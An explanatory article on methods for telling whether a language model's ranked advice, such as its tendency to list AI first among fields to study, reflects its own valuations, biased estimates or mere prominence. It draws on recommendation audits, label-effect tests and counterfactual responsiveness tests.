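# How to tell a language model's real assessment of an option from a biased ranking in its advice

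## What it means for a ranking to reflect an assessment

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing writing. People ask chat assistants built on these models what to study, what to buy and where to put their savings, and the answer is usually a ranked list. When someone asks for the five best fields to study without naming any field, artificial intelligence (AI) often comes first. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) measured this tendency across many models.

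AI can get to the top of that list for different reasons. The evidence may favour the field, the model may overestimate what the field offers, or the model may put AI first even though the figures it would give if asked favour another field. If the model overestimates AI salaries, the salaries it quotes are as doubtful as the order of the list, and asking for more figures won't help. If the figures are sound and only the order is wrong, the user can ignore the order and sort the fields by the figures.

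A *valuation* is a model's estimate of an option's worth on a stated measure, such as pay, price or quality, given separately from any ranking. A *ranking* is the order in which the model recommends options to a user. *Prominence* is how often and how high an option appears in recommendations, whether or not it deserves to. Even a large collection of recommendation lists can establish only prominence.

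### How a model produces a ranked list

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

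*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line cut into pieces, one for each candidate word. Before the throw, a low temperature makes the long pieces longer, and a high one makes the pieces more even in length. At temperature zero, the program takes the longest piece without a throw.

Suppose a model has just written "1." and, at a temperature of 1, gives 40% to "Artificial", 35% to "Medicine" and 25% to "Economics". (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over many more tokens.) At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores yield 46%, 36% and 18%. At 0.1, they yield 79%, 21% and less than 1%, and at zero the model always picks "Artificial". A user who asks a hundred times would therefore see AI ranked first every time at temperature zero but only about 40 times at temperature 1, although the model's scores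 are the same in both cases. In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this variation in commercial services.

A *near-deterministic recommendation* is an option that a model recommends in almost every answer, across repeated or reworded questions. Rewording the question is a better way to look for one than repeating it at temperature zero, which mostly reruns the same computation.

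The model writes the list one item at a time, each in light of the items before it. It can do this without first rating each field and then sorting. It may do something equivalent in its internal computation, and many recent models write out a comparison before they answer. But it may also reproduce the usual order of such lists in its training text, and the user would see the same five lines either way. The justification under each item doesn't show which happened, because the model writes it after placing the item and can argue fluently for putting medicine first about as easily as for AI.

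Economists face the same problem when they study employers. Suppose an employer hires one of two applicants who have identical records but belong to different social groups. The employer may dislike the rejected applicant's group, or may believe, correctly or incorrectly, that its members are less productive on average. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) prove that a continuum of combinations of preference and belief leads to the same hiring decisions, so observing more of these decisions doesn't reveal which combination produced them. Their review of the economics literature found that fewer than 7% of papers on discrimination considered incorrect beliefs, and researchers who leave these out will mistake an employer's error for dislike.

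When rankings alone don't show whether evaluators are expressing beliefs or preferences, their stated beliefs can separate the two, and records of true outcomes can show whether those beliefs are right. For a language model, the equivalent data are its valuations of the options it ranks and the recorded outcomes of those options.

### Three senses of "genuine"

People who ask whether a ranking is a model's genuine assessment may want to know whether it is accurate about the world. In that sense, a ranking is genuine when its order matches the recorded outcomes. For example, if fields of study are ranked by pay, graduates of the top field should have earned the most. Checking this requires both a measure and a record of outcomes. The phrase "best field to study" specifies neither, so nobody can judge such a list right or wrong until someone defines "best".

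They may instead want to know whether the ranking is consistent with the model's separate estimates. To check, one can ask the model for a valuation of each option in a fresh conversation, sort the options by those valuations, and compare that order with the ranking. A difference between the two orders is a *ranking gap*. The comparison resembles the one economists make between people's stated preferences and those revealed by their choices, which *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies to language models. However, the valuation and the ranking are both written answers rather than actual choices, such as purchases.

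Philosophers call the corresponding virtue in people structural rationality, which means that a person's beliefs and intentions fit together. *Structural Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) points out that one can tell two beliefs conflict without knowing which of them the evidence supports. Likewise, one can test for a ranking gap without using salary records to check which of the model's answers is right.

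A ranking can reflect a model's assessment only if the model has reasonably stable valuations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) faced a similar requirement in *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests honesty in language models. They treat a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing pressures the model to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. The same rule seems right for valuations. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that what we learn from a model's judgments depends on how we ask the question, as with people's stated willingness to pay. If rephrasing moves each salary estimate by thousands of dollars, a difference of a few hundred between two fields is no basis for claiming a gap.

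Finally, a "genuine" ranking can mean one that responds to relevant reasons. Medicine should fall in the ranking if the user adds that she faints at the sight of blood, but the order shouldn't change if she adds that her favourite colour is green. We can test this with a *counterfactual prompt*, a copy of the original prompt with only one factor changed. To judge the result, we have to decide which facts should matter. People can reasonably disagree about that, though not about whether two lists have the same order.

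A ranking can reflect an assessment in one of these senses but not in another. An adviser who recommends AI to everybody is accurate whenever AI is the best choice, even though he isn't responding to any reasons. An adviser with bad salary data may weigh every reason properly and never contradict himself, but still be wrong.

A model can sincerely hold a mistaken view that favours one kind of option. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the speaker's own best guess about them. They illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee trusts linesmen who happen to be mistaken, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes, so he discounts their accurate report and disallows a good goal. His call is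 honest but not truthful, because he believes it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder case, a baseball fan who expects the Orioles to win because she overrates her evidence. Her belief lacks support, but it may be consistent with everything else she thinks.

A model that learned about a field from years of excited press coverage could be in the position of either referee, because its sources may be wrong or it may give good sources the wrong weight. Either way, it overestimates pay in the field and ranks options by those estimates, so checking for contradictions between the two won't reveal the error. This fault is a *biased valuation*, an estimate that favours one kind of option over similar ones more than recorded outcomes warrant. The comparison with similar options is essential because a model that overstates every salary by 15% is inaccurate without favouring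 any option. Researchers therefore use a *matched baseline*, a set of options alike in every recorded respect except the one under test, such as jobs in the same occupation, region and industry, only some of which have an AI title.

Calling such a valuation sincere means only that the model gives the same figure when nobody has asked it to recommend anything. It doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. If the model's recommended ranking differs from the order its valuations imply, that doesn't prove deceit. Ren and colleagues call a statement a lie only if it departs from belief and is made to get someone else to accept it, and a mismatch between the two orders is not evidence of that intent.

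### Three advisers with the same first choice

Three advisers work in different towns. In each town, a student asks whether artificial intelligence, statistics or civil engineering leads to the highest starting pay, and each adviser answers "artificial intelligence". The following figures are invented and show pay in thousands of dollars a year for the three fields in that order.

| Adviser | Recorded pay in the town | Adviser's valuations | First choice |
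|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90, 84, 76 | 90, 84, 76 | AI |
| Overestimating | 80, 84, 76 | 92, 84, 76 | AI |
| Reordering | 80, 84, 76 | 80, 84, 76 | AI |

The students see only the last column. Even if they asked each adviser a hundred times, all three would give the same answer every time, and the students couldn't tell them apart.

The overestimating adviser has a biased valuation. He values AI at 92, which is 15% above the 80 in the pay records, and values the other two fields correctly. His ranking follows his valuations exactly, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the bias, and we need the pay records to detect it. If he had overstated all three fields by 15%, statistics would be at 96.6 and would correctly rank first.

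The reordering adviser's valuations, by contrast, match the records to the dollar, so checking them against outcomes would find no error. Her bias shows when her advice is compared with her own estimates, because she values statistics at 84 and AI at 80 but ranks AI first. This mismatch is a ranking gap. Her student loses 4,000 dollars a year by following the advice, the same as the overestimating adviser's student, but telling her the true salaries would change nothing because she already knows them.

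She could defend her ranking by saying that her student wanted something besides starting pay. A student who enjoys programming, or cares more about pay in ten years, may be right to prefer AI at 80 to statistics at 84. A ranking gap counts against an adviser only when the valuations and the ranking concern the same measure.

Counterfactual questions give information that neither comparison does. Suppose someone tells all three advisers that local AI pay has fallen to 60. The accurate adviser moves AI to last place, and so does the overestimating adviser if he accepts the new figure. If the reordering adviser names AI whatever the numbers are, she keeps it first, which reveals her bias. But she may follow a softer rule and treat AI as though it paid 10 more than it does, in which case the result depends on the size of the change. Her rule puts AI at 90 in the original case, enough to win,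 and at 70 after the fall, below both alternatives, so her advice changes even though her bias hasn't. A fall to 78 would reveal more, because her rule would put AI at 88 and keep it ahead of statistics at 84.

### When a label carries information

One check is to give a model two copies of a job description, one titled "AI engineer" and the other "software engineer", and compare its salary estimates. Any difference is a *label effect*, a change in the model's output when only the name or label of an option changes. A label effect is not necessarily bias, because titles are evidence. Where employers pay more for jobs with AI in the title, a model that ignored the title would estimate salaries less accurately. In the salary filings that Trabelsi and colleagues used, jobs with AI titles paid roughly 2.7% more than matched jobs without them.

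A model's estimate is biased when it responds to a detail more than the information in that detail justifies. If jobs with AI titles pay 3% more and the title raises a model's pay estimate by 3%, the response is justified. If the title raises the estimate by 10%, the pay difference leaves an excess of about 6.8% (1.10 divided by 1.03) unexplained.

How much evidence a label provides also depends on what other information the model has. When an advertisement gives no salary, the title is useful evidence about pay. Once the prompt states that the job pays 80,000 dollars, the title adds nothing about the starting salary, and real premiums for AI jobs don't justify a higher figure for the AI copy. The title might still be grounds to expect faster raises, which is a reason to state exactly which measure of pay is meant.

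Bohren and colleagues classify different treatment as accurate statistical discrimination when it rests on a correct belief about group averages. Reacting to a label by the right amount fits this category. Treating a person according to a correct average can still be unjust, but an adviser doesn't owe fields of study or products that kind of fairness. It is therefore reasonable to judge rankings of them by whether the reaction to the label matches the facts.

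Replacing a phrase with a synonym can also change a model's estimate or reorder its list, even though the question means the same thing. The *paraphrase baseline* is the amount of change that such rewording causes. A label effect needs an explanation specific to the label only if it is larger than this baseline.

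## Counting recommendations and interpreting near-certain ones

Researchers measure an option's prominence by asking a model for advice many times and recording how often the option appears and how high it ranks. The result depends on which questions they ask and which answers they count, so they should decide both before seeing any answers.

A single question is a poor sample of a domain, so Trabelsi and colleagues wrote five questions for each of four domains (investment, study, careers and startups). The career questions asked separately about work industries, job roles, career paths, professions and types of jobs. They worded each question five ways, which made 100 prompts. For example, "What are the top 5 career paths right now?" and "Name the five strongest career paths these days" are two wordings of the same question. They also gave the models a standing instruction to return exactly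 five items, from strongest to weakest, without explanations. The fixed length matters because a model that lists ten options has more chances to mention AI than one that lists five.

Researchers also need a rule for which items count as AI. Trabelsi and colleagues used a predefined dictionary of explicit AI and machine-learning terms. Such a rule would presumably count "AI-powered bookkeeping" as an AI startup idea but leave out "semiconductors", although someone who buys shares in chip makers may well be betting on AI. A broader rule would give a higher rate from the same answers.

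Automatic coding can also go badly wrong. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) corrected a count in which software had found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because it matched those two letters anywhere in the text, including inside words like "they". With word boundaries and context rules, the count fell to 437. Reading a few dozen answers by hand would have exposed the problem. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) checked 30 answers this way and found that their software had extracted 96% of the brand names correctly.

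### Why inclusion and rank belong together

Two numbers describe an option's prominence. The *inclusion rate* is the share of lists that contain it, and the *rank given inclusion* is its average position in those lists. If $m$ of $N$ lists contain AI, and $r_i$ is the highest position of an AI item in the $i$-th of those $m$ lists, then

$$\text{inclusion rate} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad \text{rank given inclusion} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

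Inclusion rate and average rank can each mislead when reported alone. Suppose 40 of 100 lists include AI, always in first place. A new version of the model leaves those lists unchanged but adds AI in fifth place to another 40. AI is now more prominent because its inclusion rate has doubled to 80%. But its average rank has worsened from 1 to 3, so someone who looked only at ranks would conclude that AI had become less prominent.

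Giving AI a rank of six whenever it is missing from a list of five would avoid this, but it would treat an option the model nearly included the same as one it would have ranked sixtieth.

How often models recommend an option and how high they rank it can give different results. In the revised version of their test, Trabelsi and colleagues found AI in 61.45% of career lists and only 41.45% of investment lists, but the models ranked AI higher in the investment lists that included it than in the career lists that did. Which of these domains gives AI more prominence therefore depends on the measure used.

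### The recommendation test in its two versions

Trabelsi and colleagues published their first results in January 2026. Proprietary models, which companies offer only as a service, included AI in 99% to 100% of study and startup lists and in 70% of investment lists. According to the text, proprietary models included AI 1.7 times as often as open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download). However, the table in the same version gives inclusion rates of 0.883 and 0.752, a ratio of only 1.17, so the 1.7 is probably a misprint.

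The revised version covers 11 newer models: four proprietary ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and seven open-weight ones. None of the models could search the web, and all ran at temperature zero. AI appeared in 827 of 1,100 lists (75.18%), with a mean rank of 1.230 when included. The gap between the two kinds of model was smaller still. The results for each model work out to AI appearing in about 78% of lists from proprietary models and about 74% from open-weight ones.

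AI's mean rank was 1.230 in the lists that included it. Each list with AI in second place or lower adds at least 1 more to the sum of ranks than a list with AI first, so AI can have ranked below first in at most 23% of these lists. It therefore came first in at least 77% of them, or roughly 58% of all lists.

The averages combine very different results. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% to 86% across models, and AI's mean rank ranged from 1.035 to 1.612. Study and startup lists almost always included AI (the published percentages imply 544 of 550), but most investment lists didn't.

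Some of the differences between domains may come from the questions themselves. One investment question, which accounts for a fifth of the investment prompts, asks for the top asset classes. The usual answers, such as shares, bonds and property, leave little room for AI. Two of the five startup questions ask for ideas for software or online software subscriptions, where many new products use AI. A different set of reasonable questions could have produced a noticeably different overall rate.

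Trabelsi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 69.00% to 81.09% for inclusion. They computed it by resampling their data 4,000 times, choosing models at random and then questions within each domain. They kept all five wordings of a question together because these tend to get similar answers, and treating them as independent questions would have made the interval too narrow. The interval accounts for the choice of questions only to the extent that the 20 questions resemble others the researchers might have written.

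Proprietary models recommended AI 88% of the time in the earlier version and 78% in the later one. The two versions tested different models, so the fall doesn't show that any particular company changed its model's behaviour.

### Does near-certainty reveal a fixed default?

In the January version, Trabelsi and colleagues took near-deterministic recommendations as a sign of a rigid default, meaning that the models name AI automatically instead of weighing the options. This inference has two problems.

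At temperature zero, a slight preference for AI produces the same answer every time, just as a strong one does, so repeating the question doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

The 100 prompts differ in wording and subject, so they provide more evidence than repeating a single prompt would. If AI appears in all 25 study lists, it does so despite changes that could have removed it, which is evidence of a consistent tendency. That tendency could still be weak, because a narrow lead on each of the 25 prompts would be enough to put AI in every list.

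The other problem, which remains at any temperature, is that a model may give the same answer every time because the answer is correct. A model that knows the capital of France will name Paris in response to a hundred rewordings of the question, and that isn't a rigid default. Similarly, if AI really is among the five best fields to study, a well-informed adviser will include it every time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little the repetition adds. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the model has a rigid default, $S$ the hypothesis that it has a sound assessment favouring AI, and $R$ the observation that it recommends AI almost every time:

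$$\frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(S \mid R)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid S)}$$

Suppose a model with a rigid default would give a hundred identical recommendations with probability 0.99, and a model with a sound assessment would do so with probability 0.95. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.04, so someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should still think them nearly equally likely after seeing the recommendations.

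The strength of the evidence from a near-constant recommendation depends on how much a sound adviser's answers would vary, which the recommendation test doesn't measure. Reasonable people disagree about the best field to study, unlike the capital of France, so a sound adviser might name different fields on different occasions. If the probability of near-constant recommendation under $S$ were only 0.5, the fraction would be about 2, which is modest evidence for a default. But an adviser with one settled opinion on a disputed question also repeats it, and including AI somewhere among five fields is compatible with many opinions about which field is best. Counterfactual prompts that change the user's circumstances are more informative.

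The revised version drops the argument from determinism. Trabelsi and colleagues now call the result *AI prominence* and reserve *bias* for their experiments with recorded outcomes. Their reason is that no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear, which is also why they didn't test the 75.18% against any expected value. They also acknowledge that all their prompts ask for the options that are best or most promising now, a wording that other researchers have found makes models recommend AI more often.

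This more cautious position seems right. A rate of 75% would be too high if AI deserved a place in half of the lists and too low if it deserved a place in all of them. The prompts don't include a measure, such as graduate pay, for deciding how often it deserves one.

### How many times to ask

Most people use chat assistants at a temperature above zero, so a single answer is one draw from a range of possible answers. Żatuchin divides the variation in a measured quantity $Y$, such as the number of brands in an answer, into five parts:

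$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{tok}} + \sigma^2_{P} + \sigma^2_{M} + \sigma^2_{V,T} + \sigma^2_{\text{int}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{tok}}$ is the variation from the random choice of tokens, $\sigma^2_P$ from the wording of the prompt, and $\sigma^2_M$ from differences between models. The term $\sigma^2_{V,T}$ covers changes over time, including changes a company makes to its service without announcing a new version. The remaining term covers combinations of these sources, such as a wording that affects one model but not another.

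Repeating an identical prompt averages out only $\sigma^2_{\text{tok}}$. Suppose that $\sigma^2_{\text{tok}}$ and $\sigma^2_P$ are both 4, and that a researcher collects 100 answers from one model. If all 100 come from one wording, their average has a variance of $4/100 + 4 = 4.04$. Spreading the same number of answers over 20 wordings, with five repeats each, reduces the variance to $4/100 + 4/20 = 0.24$.

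Showing that a model almost always recommends an option may take more runs than people expect. If a model includes AI with probability $p$ in each independent run, it includes AI in all of $n$ runs with probability $p^n$. A model whose true rate is 74% will still include AI in all of ten runs about 5% of the time. Ruling out a true rate below 95% at that same 5% threshold takes 59 consecutive runs that include AI.

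For other purposes, Żatuchin recommends a pilot of about ten runs per prompt. The researcher uses the pilot to estimate how much the averages differ between cells, where a cell is one model answering one prompt ($\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}$), and how much repeated answers differ within a cell ($\sigma^2_\epsilon$). The reliability of averages over $n$ runs is then

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cell}} + \sigma^2_\epsilon/n}$$

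$G$ ranges from 0, when the differences between averages are all noise, to 1, when they are all real. Setting $G = 0.80$ and solving for $n$ gives $n = 4\sigma^2_\epsilon/\sigma^2_{\text{cell}}$.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on what one is comparing. In a dataset where three models answered 250 different questions about brands, the variance was 0.414 between cells and 0.080 within them. The rule gives 0.77 runs, so one is enough. In another dataset, one model answered five versions of the same question about gifts. The versions hardly differed from one another, and the rule gave 56 runs, but this estimate was so uncertain that it had no upper limit.

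Żatuchin's figures concern how many brands an answer names, so a high $G$ doesn't show that the model names the same brands each time. A model that always names five brands has a perfectly stable count even if the five are never the same. One run may be enough to learn that questions about banks produce longer lists than questions about airlines, but it won't show which bank the model usually recommends.

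Detecting a difference between two conditions is harder still. Żatuchin simulated one model and one prompt under two conditions. With five runs per condition, the usual rank-based test detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. A difference is "large" here if an answer from one condition has the higher count 47 percentage points more often than an answer from the other.

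These numbers come from a corrected version of the protocol. The original recommended fixed tiers of 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmation and 15 to 20 for rigorous studies. Żatuchin later found that the analysis code had replaced the study data with synthetic data it generated itself, and that another measure had counted the word "Research" in each answer instead of brands. The corrected version withdraws the tiers and keeps only the rule based on a pilot.

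Żatuchin also has a commercial interest, since he is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, whose product uses the protocol. His research group collected all five datasets behind it. One might expect a company that sells repeated queries to recommend many of them, although the correction lowered the number for the 250-question dataset. The group also ran a preregistered test of the formula on three public datasets from other researchers, and it successfully predicted reliability in 37 of 39 cases. Those datasets contain political questionnaires and benchmark tests, so they support the arithmetic, which is standard in measurement theory, more than any particular number of runs for brand recommendations.

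### How much lists change between identical questions

Other groups have measured how often the recommendations themselves change. Most studied generative search engines, which write answers from web pages they look up, so their figures include changes in the search results as well as the random choice of words.

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses and found that two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. The same rate would result if every prompt had a favourite that came first in 80% of answers and one rival that came first in the other 20%, because two answers would then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Real prompts surely vary, and some have a near-certain first item while others have several likely ones.

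The number of runs needed depends on how far ahead the leading option is. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that seven or eight runs were enough to identify a clear leader, but identified a close one only about half the time. Even 25 runs identified a close leader only 60% of the time. Sampling error is a likely reason. If one option comes first in 45% of answers and another in 40%, the difference between their observed shares after 25 runs has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, much larger than the true lead of five points.

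Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes research by Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers. Volunteers ran 2,961 prompts, and the chance of getting the same list of brands twice from ChatGPT or Google's AI search was below 1 in 100. But two lists fail this test if they differ in even one place. If each of ten places matched independently with probability 0.6, whole lists would match only 0.6% of the time, although most places would agree on average. Search Engine Land's account of the same research concludes that positions are too unstable to track, but that how often a brand appears may still be informative.

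Studies also find that the set of brands named in answers changes a lot. According to *Don't Measure Once* (2026), the brands in answers to the same prompts overlapped by only 45% to 59% between consecutive days. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google's Gemini and with AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. ChatGPT's product recommendations differed between repetitions about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews. Whether an answer named any brand or product at all was more stable, changing in only 11% to 13% of queries.

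*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) found more stability. When researchers repeated a test with the same presentation, the top product stayed the same for 80% of brands. The order of the candidates mattered more. Product pages rewritten with one method for attracting recommendations took 73.8% of first places on ChatGPT in one order and 93.8% in the reverse order. A researcher who repeated the test many times in only one order could have obtained a steady figure without noticing that it depended on the order.

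Results in these studies vary with the service, the question and the measure, so it is hard to call AI advice stable or unstable in general. AI appeared in 544 of 550 study and startup lists, but the order could still have differed each time. Someone reporting a near-certain recommendation should therefore say whether what recurs is the option's presence in the list, its first place or the whole list.

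### What an audit of brands leaves open

Researchers can measure an option's prominence precisely by asking enough questions enough times, and still not know why it is prominent. Monaco and colleagues ran a large audit of this kind in Italy, putting 80 shopping questions to three generative search engines. The questions covered insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. They asked each question ten times in every condition, with and without web search and with and without a description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers.

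Monaco and colleagues measured a brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name and found that the engines mentioned brands in the top fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Brands with ten times as many searches had, on average, about 0.9 more mentions per 100 answers. Web search made almost no difference to this figure, but describing the buyer reduced it somewhat.

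Popular brands may get more recommendations because they sell better products or offer more of them, in which case an adviser should mention them more often. They also appear more in the text models learn from, so a model may recall them more easily whatever their merits. Monaco and colleagues included a brand only if at least one engine had mentioned it five times or more, so their comparison also leaves out any good brand that the engines rarely or never recommend.

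They point out that an audit can't separate a preference for a brand's name from a preference for what its pages contain, so they ran an experiment to separate the two. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. With its real brand and product name, that page had an average rank of 3.21. With invented names, its average rank was 3.65, which is 0.44 places lower.

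The experiment confirms that a familiar name helps, but it doesn't fully explain the audit. When the researchers put other real brands on the page, they couldn't distinguish any advantage for the more popular brand from chance. So the models favoured familiar names over unfamiliar ones, but didn't clearly favour the best-known names. This may be because popularity matters mostly at an earlier stage, when a model has to come up with brands to mention. The experiment skipped that stage by supplying all five pages.

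Neither study can show how often an engine should mention each brand. To establish that, Monaco and colleagues propose comparing the recommendations with an independent inventory of what is on the market, matched for price and specification. If two insurers offer the same cover at the same price and an engine mentions one of them three times as often, price and cover cannot explain the difference.

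## Changing the facts that should change the advice

A *responsiveness test* uses counterfactual prompts to change a fact about the user, such as her goal or budget, and checks whether the recommendation changes as it should. Repeating or rewording a question can't show whether the advice depends on the user's circumstances, because those stay the same.

A model can fail by giving the same advice after a relevant fact changes, for example by still recommending a 28,000-dollar course to someone who has 20,000 dollars. It can also fail by changing its advice when an irrelevant fact changes. Tests need both kinds of change, because if every change is relevant, a model that gives a new answer whenever the prompt looks different may appear to be responding to the relevant facts.

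### Four users and three courses

The test is easiest to score when the prompt lists the options with their figures, because the right answer then follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. The prompt would leave out the last column.

| Course | Cost | Starting pay | Pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28 | 90 | 62 |
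| Statistics | 18 | 84 | 66 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 73 | 68 |

In the original prompt, the user has $30,000 to spend and wants the highest starting pay, so the model should rank AI first. Four other user profiles each change one fact about her.

| New fact | Correct first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She has 20,000 dollars | Statistics | She can't afford the AI course |
| She wants the most left from her first year's pay after the cost of the course | Cybersecurity | 68 is more than 66 or 62 |
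| She has 29,000 dollars | AI | She can still afford it |
| Her favourite colour is green | AI | Colour has no bearing on pay |

The 29,000-dollar profile detects a model that suggests something cheaper whenever a budget shrinks, even if the best course is still affordable. The new-goal profile detects a mild bias that a tight budget would hide. For example, a model that treats AI as though it paid 10,000 dollars more than it does will still drop AI when the user can't afford it, but will keep AI first under the new goal, at 72 against 68 for cybersecurity.

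Let $H$ be the share of answers to the first two profiles that put the correct new course first, and $F$ the share of answers to the last two that put anything other than AI first. A score for correct movement is

$$S = H - F$$

A model that always answers correctly scores 1. A model that always names AI scores 0, although half of its answers are right, and one that picks at random scores about −0.33. Suppose a model is run 20 times on each profile. It correctly names statistics 18 times and cybersecurity 14 times, but switches away from AI six times for the 29,000-dollar user and twice for the user who likes green. Then $H$ is 32/40, $F$ is 8/40 and $S$ is 0.6. The four counts are worth reporting too, because different mixes of failures can produce the same score.

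The researcher should also run the original prompt 20 times, shuffling the order of the courses. If the model recommends something other than AI in two of those runs as well, the two times it did so after the mention of green are not evidence that colour affected its advice.

A high score shows that the model can use these facts when the prompt includes the figures. The model might still fail to use them when a user asks an open question without a table, as most people do when they want advice.

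### Consumer types that appear only in the wording

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, used open questions in a framework called ChoiceEval. They defined nine types of consumer, such as budget-conscious buyers, people who put health first and people who want the newest technology. GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics, 2,070 in all. In March 2025, the researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each model every question in a fresh chat and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer.

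For each topic, Rienecker and colleagues identified the option that a model recommended most often and the share of its answers that included it. That share averaged 75.9% across topics for GPT-4o, 71.2% for Gemini and 70.3% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o included Samsung in 97.1% of its smartphone answers and Tesla in 92.2% of its electric-car answers. The researchers conclude that the models' preferences are stable across types of consumer.

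The averages don't quite support this. Each type of consumer accounts for about 11% of the questions on a topic, and GPT-4o left Tesla out of about 8% of its answers. If all of those answers went to budget-conscious buyers, that group would have seen Tesla only about 30% of the time, a strong response to budget. Samsung's rate could vary less between groups, since it must appear in at least about 74% of the answers to any one group. But Samsung sells phones at most prices, so a sound adviser could name it to nearly everyone.

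Rienecker and colleagues report one result by type of consumer: the United States was among the top three travel destinations and wine countries for every type. They also ran the questions five times and found that the rankings of laptop brands barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.952 between runs. Those runs repeated the same questions, so they don't test whether the rankings respond to changed facts.

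A larger problem is that the researchers gave the models no profile of the user, although the consumer types shaped the wording of the questions. The researchers worked from Sweden, and nine of the ten cities that GPT-4o recommended most for a weekend getaway were in the United States. That is poor advice for someone in Stockholm, but a model can only guess without the user's location. Adding "I live in Stockholm" to the same questions and counting the recommendations again would be a proper responsiveness test.

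### Investors who differ in age and appetite for risk

It's clearer what should change in investment advice, because an investor's age and risk tolerance both affect what she should hold. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest 10,000 dollars. The investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and was willing to take few, some or a lot of risks. They gave each chatbot each of the nine combinations ten times, 270 prompts in total, and requested a table of named investments and amounts.

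Winder and colleagues compared the portfolios with a global Vanguard stock fund. Across four studies, the chatbots' portfolios were riskier on all five measures: concentration in the United States, concentration in particular sectors, chasing recent trends, reliance on active managers, and fees. In one follow-up, the researchers added a broad instruction meant to reduce bias. Trend chasing then no longer differed from the fund's, but both kinds of concentration and the use of active managers remained higher.

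This is evidence of a general tilt in the advice, but not enough to show that the advice failed to adapt, because a single benchmark can't be right for all nine investors. A fund made up entirely of shares is too risky for a cautious 50-year-old who will soon need the money, so good advice for him should differ from that benchmark. Responsiveness could be measured by comparing the investors with each other, for example by checking how many fewer shares the cautious 50-year-old got than a bold investor of the same age. The design allows this because it varies age and risk tolerance separately.

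Trabelsi and colleagues cite *Biased echoes* and two other papers for several findings, including that models tend to recommend the same asset class to very different investors, but they don't say which of the three papers found this. The five measures in *Biased echoes* don't include how often different investors receive the same asset class, so the study is better evidence for a shared tilt than for one repeated recommendation.

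*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why advice might not adapt to the user. In a laboratory study, people consulted language models about investments, and personalised advice improved their decisions only when the model had accurate information about their preferences. With complex investors, contradictory statements and the model's own fabrications could make what it learned no more accurate than chance. A model may therefore give two investors the same advice because it has misunderstood them. Before treating unchanged advice as a fixed default, a tester should ask the model to restate the user's goal and budget after it makes its recommendation.

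Counting recommendations by fund company can also hide differences in the advice. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), all seven models recommended Vanguard most often for mutual funds, with a share ranging from 24% for Llama-3.1-405B to 90% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Vanguard sells both bond funds and share funds, so two investors could both get Vanguard and end up with very different portfolios.

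### Cues that turn a purchase into a treat

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) studied how easily a model's choice changes. In about 140,000 trials covering 100 products, such as a chef's knife, they asked 12 models to choose between a standard version and a better but more expensive one. Some prompts included a cue that framed the purchase as a pleasure (a *hedonic* cue) or as a practical task (a *functional* cue).

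On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often after a hedonic cue as after a functional one, but the effect varied widely by cue. They chose it 248% more often when the buyer called the purchase a treat after a small reward than when she called it an ordinary purchase, and 36% more often when she paid with a gift card than when she paid from a checking account.

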